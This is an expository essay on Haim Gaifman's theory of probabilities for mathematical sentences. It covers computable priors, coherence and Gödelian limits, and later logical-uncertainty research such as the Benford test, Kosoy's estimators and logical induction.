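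### The coin with a hidden rule

Conditionalization can fail to account for a similar shift. Gaifman's example is a coin whose outcomes secretly follow an algorithm. An observer who takes the coin to be fair gives heads probability 1/2 on each toss, whatever happened earlier. After 60 tosses, the observer notices a simple rule that fits all of them. Nearly anyone would now expect toss 61 to follow the rule, but conditionalizing the original probabilities on the 60 results still gives 1/2. To expect the rule to continue, the observer has to replace the original probabilities rather than update them.

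One could answer that the observer should have given the rule a non-zero prior from the start. A prior of 2^−40 would have been enough, because 60 matching tosses multiply the odds in favour of the rule by 2^60 and bring them to about a million to one. Conditionalization cannot raise a prior of 0, which is the argument for non-dogmatism. For conditionalization to work in every case, the observer would need a non-zero prior for every rule that might turn up.

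Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, worked out what this would require. Their language combines arithmetic with statements such as "toss n lands heads". As in Gaifman's 1964 theory, all arithmetical truths get probability 1, so the only uncertainty is about the tosses. They rank priors by how hard it is to define the probabilities they give to simple combinations of outcomes, and the lowest rank they use consists of the computable priors.

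No computable prior gives every computable rule a positive probability. The proof develops an argument by Hilary Putnam. Given a computable prior, one can construct a sequence of tosses by choosing, at each step, the outcome that the prior makes less likely given the sequence so far. A program can generate this sequence, so it follows a computable rule. But the prior never gives the next outcome a probability much above 1/2, however long the rule has held. The probability can slightly exceed 1/2 because a computer can't always determine which of two nearly equal probabilities is larger. If it never exceeds 0.6, the first 20 outcomes together have a prior probability below 0.00004, and the whole infinite sequence has probability 0.

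Another computable prior can include this rule, but the same construction then produces a different rule that the new prior excludes. Gaifman and Snir prove that a prior one rank higher can give non-zero probability to every hypothesis that any computable prior allows. The same pattern holds at each rank, so allowing more hypotheses requires a more complex prior. Every definable prior still gives probability 0 to some hypotheses, including the hypothesis that toss n lands heads exactly when n is the code number of a true sentence of arithmetic.

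These ranks are very coarse, as the two authors acknowledge, and even the lowest includes calculations that would outlast the universe. An agent who has to ration Rabin tests can compute far less than that rank allows. Still, the construction needs little beyond the prior, so a similar trade-off probably holds among priors that a person or a machine could use.

### What no computer can do

In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) examine the probabilities this system gives to all its sentences, including arithmetical ones. None of the priors on the full language is definable in arithmetic, because defining one would also define the set of true arithmetical sentences, and Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic can't define its own truth. Gaifman and Snir knew this and called a prior definable if its values on the simple observational sentences were definable.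 Mercier and colleagues object that this definition removes the reason for having arithmetic in the language.

They then weaken the requirement so that only the theorems of standard (Peano) arithmetic must have probability 1. Some priors of this kind are computable in the limit, meaning that for each sentence a program can produce a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right value. But no one can tell at any stage how close the current estimate is, and the three authors regard such a prior as useless in practice.

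They also prove that no prior of this kind is computable outright. If one were, a program could go through all the sentences in order and accept each sentence or its negation, always keeping the joint probability of everything accepted so far above 0. At least one of the two choices always keeps it above 0, and the program could find such a choice by approximating the probabilities closely enough. It would then list a consistent set of sentences that includes the axioms and decides every question in arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

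This strengthens the case against coherence as a working standard. Gaifman's examples show that coherence can take more computation than it is worth, and the theorem shows that no computer could achieve it for arithmetic as a whole, even with unlimited time. The theorem has no bearing on 2^400 − 593, because a program can always find out whether a given number is prime. The only obstacle there is the amount of computation.

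Mercier and colleagues suggest dropping the requirement that an agent know every theorem. It might be enough that an agent who has learned both A and "if A, then B" becomes certain of B. They don't discuss Gaifman's 2004 paper, but his agent already meets a requirement much like this one for the sentences in S.

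## What later research on logical uncertainty took from the paper

In the 2010s, researchers who wanted a theory of reliable AI systems began studying logical uncertainty. Several of them cited Gaifman's 2004 paper for the problem it addresses, but their methods differ from his.

### The papers that cite it

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. They cite the 2004 paper for one claim, that "almost all practical reasoning is done under some form of logical uncertainty".

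Their example is a box containing a complicated machine that takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. A person may know exactly which machine is in the box and still be unable to work out which chute the ball will come out of. An AI system faces the same difficulty whenever it reasons about the effects of a plan or a piece of software.

Soares and Fallenstein turn to other work for the theory itself, crediting Gaifman's 1964 paper and a 2014 report by Paul Christiano with the standard account of coherence, in which probabilities are weights on complete, consistent theories. Because a limited reasoner can't check that a theory is consistent, Soares and Fallenstein suggest giving weight to any assignment of truth values that looks consistent so far, and dropping it when a contradiction turns up. This is close to Pettigrew's personally possible worlds.

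MIRI's *New report* (2014) reproduces the abstract of a report by Christiano, who was a UC Berkeley student and MIRI research associate. The abstract describes a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to logical sentences and updating those probabilities on observations. The main difficulty was to relax logical consistency enough for a limited reasoner while keeping useful inferences and correct updating. Gaifman's four conditions are an earlier attempt at much the same compromise.

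*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) also cites the 2004 paper, as one of four sources for the field's goal of finding an algorithm that takes any sentence and returns a probability that it is true. It cites the 1964 paper separately, for a version of the problem in which the probabilities need not be computable, even in the limit.

Newcomers have also found the 2004 paper through web forums, where contributors have recommended it as an introduction to the subject.

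### The Benford test

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a simple test for any such algorithm, using the first digits of a sequence of numbers that quickly become enormous. The first number is 3^3, or 27, and the second is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below it, and probably nobody will ever find its first digit.

All these numbers are powers of 3, and the proportion of powers of 3 that begin with a 1 is log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%, as Benford's law predicts. If we can't compute the first digit, 0.301 seems the only reasonable probability for "the first digit is 1". An algorithm passes the Benford test if its probabilities for these sentences approach log₁₀ 2 as the sequence goes on.

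A programmer could cheat by writing 0.301 into the program. The generalised test therefore requires the algorithm to find the right frequency of provable sentences in any sequence of provable or refutable sentences that looks like tosses of a biased coin. A sequence looks like this, roughly, if no simple program can quickly pick out a part of it where the frequency differs by more than chance would explain.

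Gaifman left open which class of similar cases should supply a probability, and Garrabrant and colleagues propose an algorithm that addresses this question. To test a candidate probability P for a sentence, the algorithm uses short programs that accept the sentence. One program defines a class of similar sentences, and a second acts as a challenger by narrowing the class. The algorithm takes the sentences in the narrowed class that it can already prove or refute, and compares the proportion it can prove with P. It then returns the P that does best against its strongest challenger. It penalizes complicated classes and gives complicated challengers less weight.

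They prove that this algorithm passes the generalised test. However, the theorem does not help with 2^400 − 593, because a fast program can identify the primes exactly, so the sentences "n is prime" do not behave like coin tosses. The theorem also concerns only the limit of a sequence, so it guarantees nothing about any one sentence.

### Kosoy's number plate

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, also cites the 2004 paper, as one of five works on probabilities for mathematical questions. In Kosoy's opening example, which could almost be Gaifman's, a car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers odds of ten to one that the number is composite.

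About 6% of numbers around the size of 7,614,829 are prime. This number is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which raises the chance that it is prime to 22% on Kosoy's rounded figures. The bet that it is prime is worth taking at any probability above 1 in 11, so a sensible person would accept it. They would lose, because 7,614,829 = 271 × 28,099.

Kosoy doubts that every mathematical sentence has a meaningful probability of this kind. Anyone can settle the bet on the number plate in a predictable time. In 2016, nobody could predict when a bet that there are no odd perfect numbers would be settled, because no finite search could confirm it and nobody knew whether a proof existed or how long it would take to find. Bets on the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the possible sizes of infinite sets, are even harder to settle because the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it.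 Kosoy's doubt applies to Gaifman's use of experts' odds on open conjectures, but not to his primality examples.

Kosoy starts with a class of questions and a probability distribution over them, much like Gaifman's heap of numbered stones. An estimator gives each question a probability, and its error is the average squared difference between that probability and the truth value, 1 or 0. The estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time algorithm has a noticeably smaller error. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.

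Optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. If no number has both of two properties, then under suitable conditions the sum of their estimators is an optimal estimator for having either one. Dividing the estimator for "both L and M" by the one for M gives an optimal estimator for L among numbers with property M, provided M is not too rare. Gaifman takes this formula for conditional probability from the standard theory, whereas Kosoy derives it from accuracy. But Kosoy's result depends on a distribution over numbers, which a single number plate does not determine.

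### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) does not cite Gaifman's 2004 paper, though people sometimes describe that paper as a source for logical induction. The bibliography of the version revised in 2020 lists Gaifman's 1964 paper and his 1982 paper with Snir. A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), cites the same two.

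Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a probability of 0.5 means the reasoner will buy or sell a share for 50 cents. The reasoner posts new prices each day, and traders buy and sell at those prices while a theorem prover gradually lists consequences of some axioms.

On any given day, a trader's shares have a range of possible values, one for each assignment of true or false to sentences that is consistent with the prover's output so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit.

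Many good properties follow from this requirement. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so prices have to converge. If "the nth digit of π is a 7" kept a price of 15 cents for large n, a trader who sold these shares would gain about 5 cents on each, on average. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, assuming no efficient method predicts the digits.

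Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. For any trader whose orders change continuously with the price, there are prices at which it makes no trade. The algorithm merges more and more traders into a single "supertrader" and each day searches for prices at which the supertrader makes no trade. Continuity is needed because a trader that buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or more would trade at every price.

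### What Gaifman's earlier papers supplied

The prices may be incoherent on any given day, but their limits are coherent in the sense Gaifman formalised in 1964.

Garrabrant and colleagues credit several papers, including the 1982 paper, with requiring non-dogmatism, an idea they trace back to Carnap. In a logical inductor, the limiting price of a sentence is above 0 unless the axioms refute it. If the limiting price of an unrefuted sentence were 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents and so on. The trader would accumulate an unlimited number of shares in a sentence that the prover never rules out, without ever spending more than $1 in total.

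This requirement is broader than the one in the 1982 paper. Gaifman and Snir wanted non-zero priors for hypotheses about data, such as coin tosses, and gave every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1. A logical inductor never becomes certain of a true sentence that is unprovable from its axioms.

Garrabrant and colleagues also discuss a property they call Gaifman inductivity, after the 1964 paper. A reasoner is Gaifman inductive if its belief in a universal claim, such as "every number has property F", approaches certainty as the set of instances it has seen grows to include every number.

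Logical inductors cannot be Gaifman inductive. For any particular number, a computer can check whether it is the code of a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of arithmetic. If the axioms are consistent, no number is the code of such a proof, but Gödel showed that the axioms cannot then prove this general claim. Non-dogmatism therefore keeps the claim's limiting probability below 1, however many instances the reasoner checks. Giving up non-dogmatism would not help, because no computable method can be both coherent in the limit and Gaifman inductive.

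The conflict does not arise in Gaifman's 2004 proposal. A finite set S contains only finitely many instances of a universal claim, so his agent never sees them all.

### How the two proposals differ

Gaifman's theory and logical induction both use a finite list of sentences at any one time. In Gaifman's theory, a sentence outside the list S has no probability. In logical induction, a sentence missing from the day's list has price 0, so a sentence and its negation can both have price 0 until the list includes them.

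Gaifman's approach and logical induction also handle new proofs differently. Gaifman's agent decides when to enlarge S and conditionalizes on what it finds. In logical induction, the prover runs on its own schedule, and prices move because the supertrader's demands change. Garrabrant and colleagues admit in their 2017 account that this way of updating beliefs is not very transparent.

Gaifman's conditions apply at every moment. In his stronger version, if S contains a local proof that two sentences exclude each other, their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Logical induction constrains only the long run. One could replace the first million days of prices with arbitrary numbers and still have a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profits in a million days. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct may do better, but they describe its running time as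 abysmal and give no computable bound on how soon its prices become accurate. Gaifman's conditions therefore offer firmer guarantees to someone with a deadline, but they guarantee only that the probabilities fit together, not that they are accurate.

The probabilities in Gaifman's theory come from outside it, for example from Rabin's theorem or from experts. In logical induction they come from competition among traders, each of whom may have noticed only one pattern. For example, if a sentence and its negation each cost 30 cents, a trader who doesn't know what the sentence means can buy one share of each for 60 cents and will receive $1 if the prover settles the question.

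Logical induction accounts for the effort of reasoning less fully than Gaifman does. The traders have to be efficient, but the reasoner that combines them does not. It also has no obvious way to direct its effort towards a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Garrabrant and colleagues list this as an open problem and trace it to Savage. Gaifman's agent can at least choose an S that bears on the question, and can stop when another test would take more effort than it saves.

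### Probabilities before the proof

Garrabrant and colleagues object to earlier proposals that require P(A) ≤ P(B) only once someone has proved that A implies B, because these proposals don't specify what the probabilities should be before the proof. Their paper names Hacking and Christiano, not Gaifman, but the objection also applies to Gaifman's four conditions, which leave the probability of "91 is prime" entirely open until someone divides 91 by 7.

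Gaifman could reply that the ordinary probability axioms also only constrain how probabilities combine, and that people get the numbers from data. This seems a good reply for primality, where the frequency of primes and Rabin's bound provide the data.

It is less convincing for an example that Garrabrant and colleagues give. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. This gave mathematicians some reason to be more confident of the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2. Gaifman's agent could conditionalize on Zhang's theorem, but how much more confident it became would depend on the probability it had already given to both statements being true. The four conditions don't determine that probability, and there is no obvious set of similar conjectures to count.

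Logical induction only partly avoids the objection. It assigns a probability to the twin prime conjecture, and over long sequences of similar statements its probabilities eventually match the fraction that are true. But no theorem guarantees that the probability of a single conjecture is reasonable at a particular time, and two logical inductors may give it very different probabilities before a proof or refutation appears.

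### Fragmented minds and fair bets

Philosophers, including Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, have placed Gaifman's work among several attempts to do without logical omniscience in probability theory. Elga and Rayo develop the idea that minds are fragmented, which David Lewis illustrated with an example from his own life in Princeton. He once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He relied on different beliefs on different occasions and did not put them together.

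Elga and Rayo represent a person's state of mind by a family of probability functions, each for use in different circumstances. As the person's attention shifts, new batches of obvious logical facts become available. The person chooses what to attend to next by comparing expected benefits. This is much like choosing S, so their theory covers a decision that Gaifman leaves to rough judgement.

Robert Stalnaker had earlier combined fragmentation with the view that mathematical knowledge is knowledge about language. On this view, Mersenne was mistaken about which proposition the sentence "2^67 − 1 is prime" expresses, and his beliefs can still be represented as a set of possible worlds. In *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Tang (2023) argue that this combination fails. If they are right, that is a reason to consider theories like Gaifman's, which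 attach probabilities to sentences instead of sets of worlds.

Dogramaci (2018) turns Hacking's proposal into rules for how probabilities should change during reasoning. These rules concern only logical facts that a person knows, so they avoid Gaifman's difficulty with unnoticed local proofs.

Another approach is to ask what would make a bet on an unproved statement fair. MacFie (2017) does this in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, using a model that draws on probability and the theory of algorithms, and also considers markets in which traders have limited computing power. MacFie connects this work to Doron Zeilberger's notion of "semi-rigorous" proofs. In 1993 Zeilberger imagined a future paper announcing that Goldbach's conjecture was true with probability above 0.99999, and that certainty would cost $10 billion. MacFie argues that such proofs would be partly subjective.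 Gaifman's figure for 2^400 − 593 is too, because it depends on a choice of prior.
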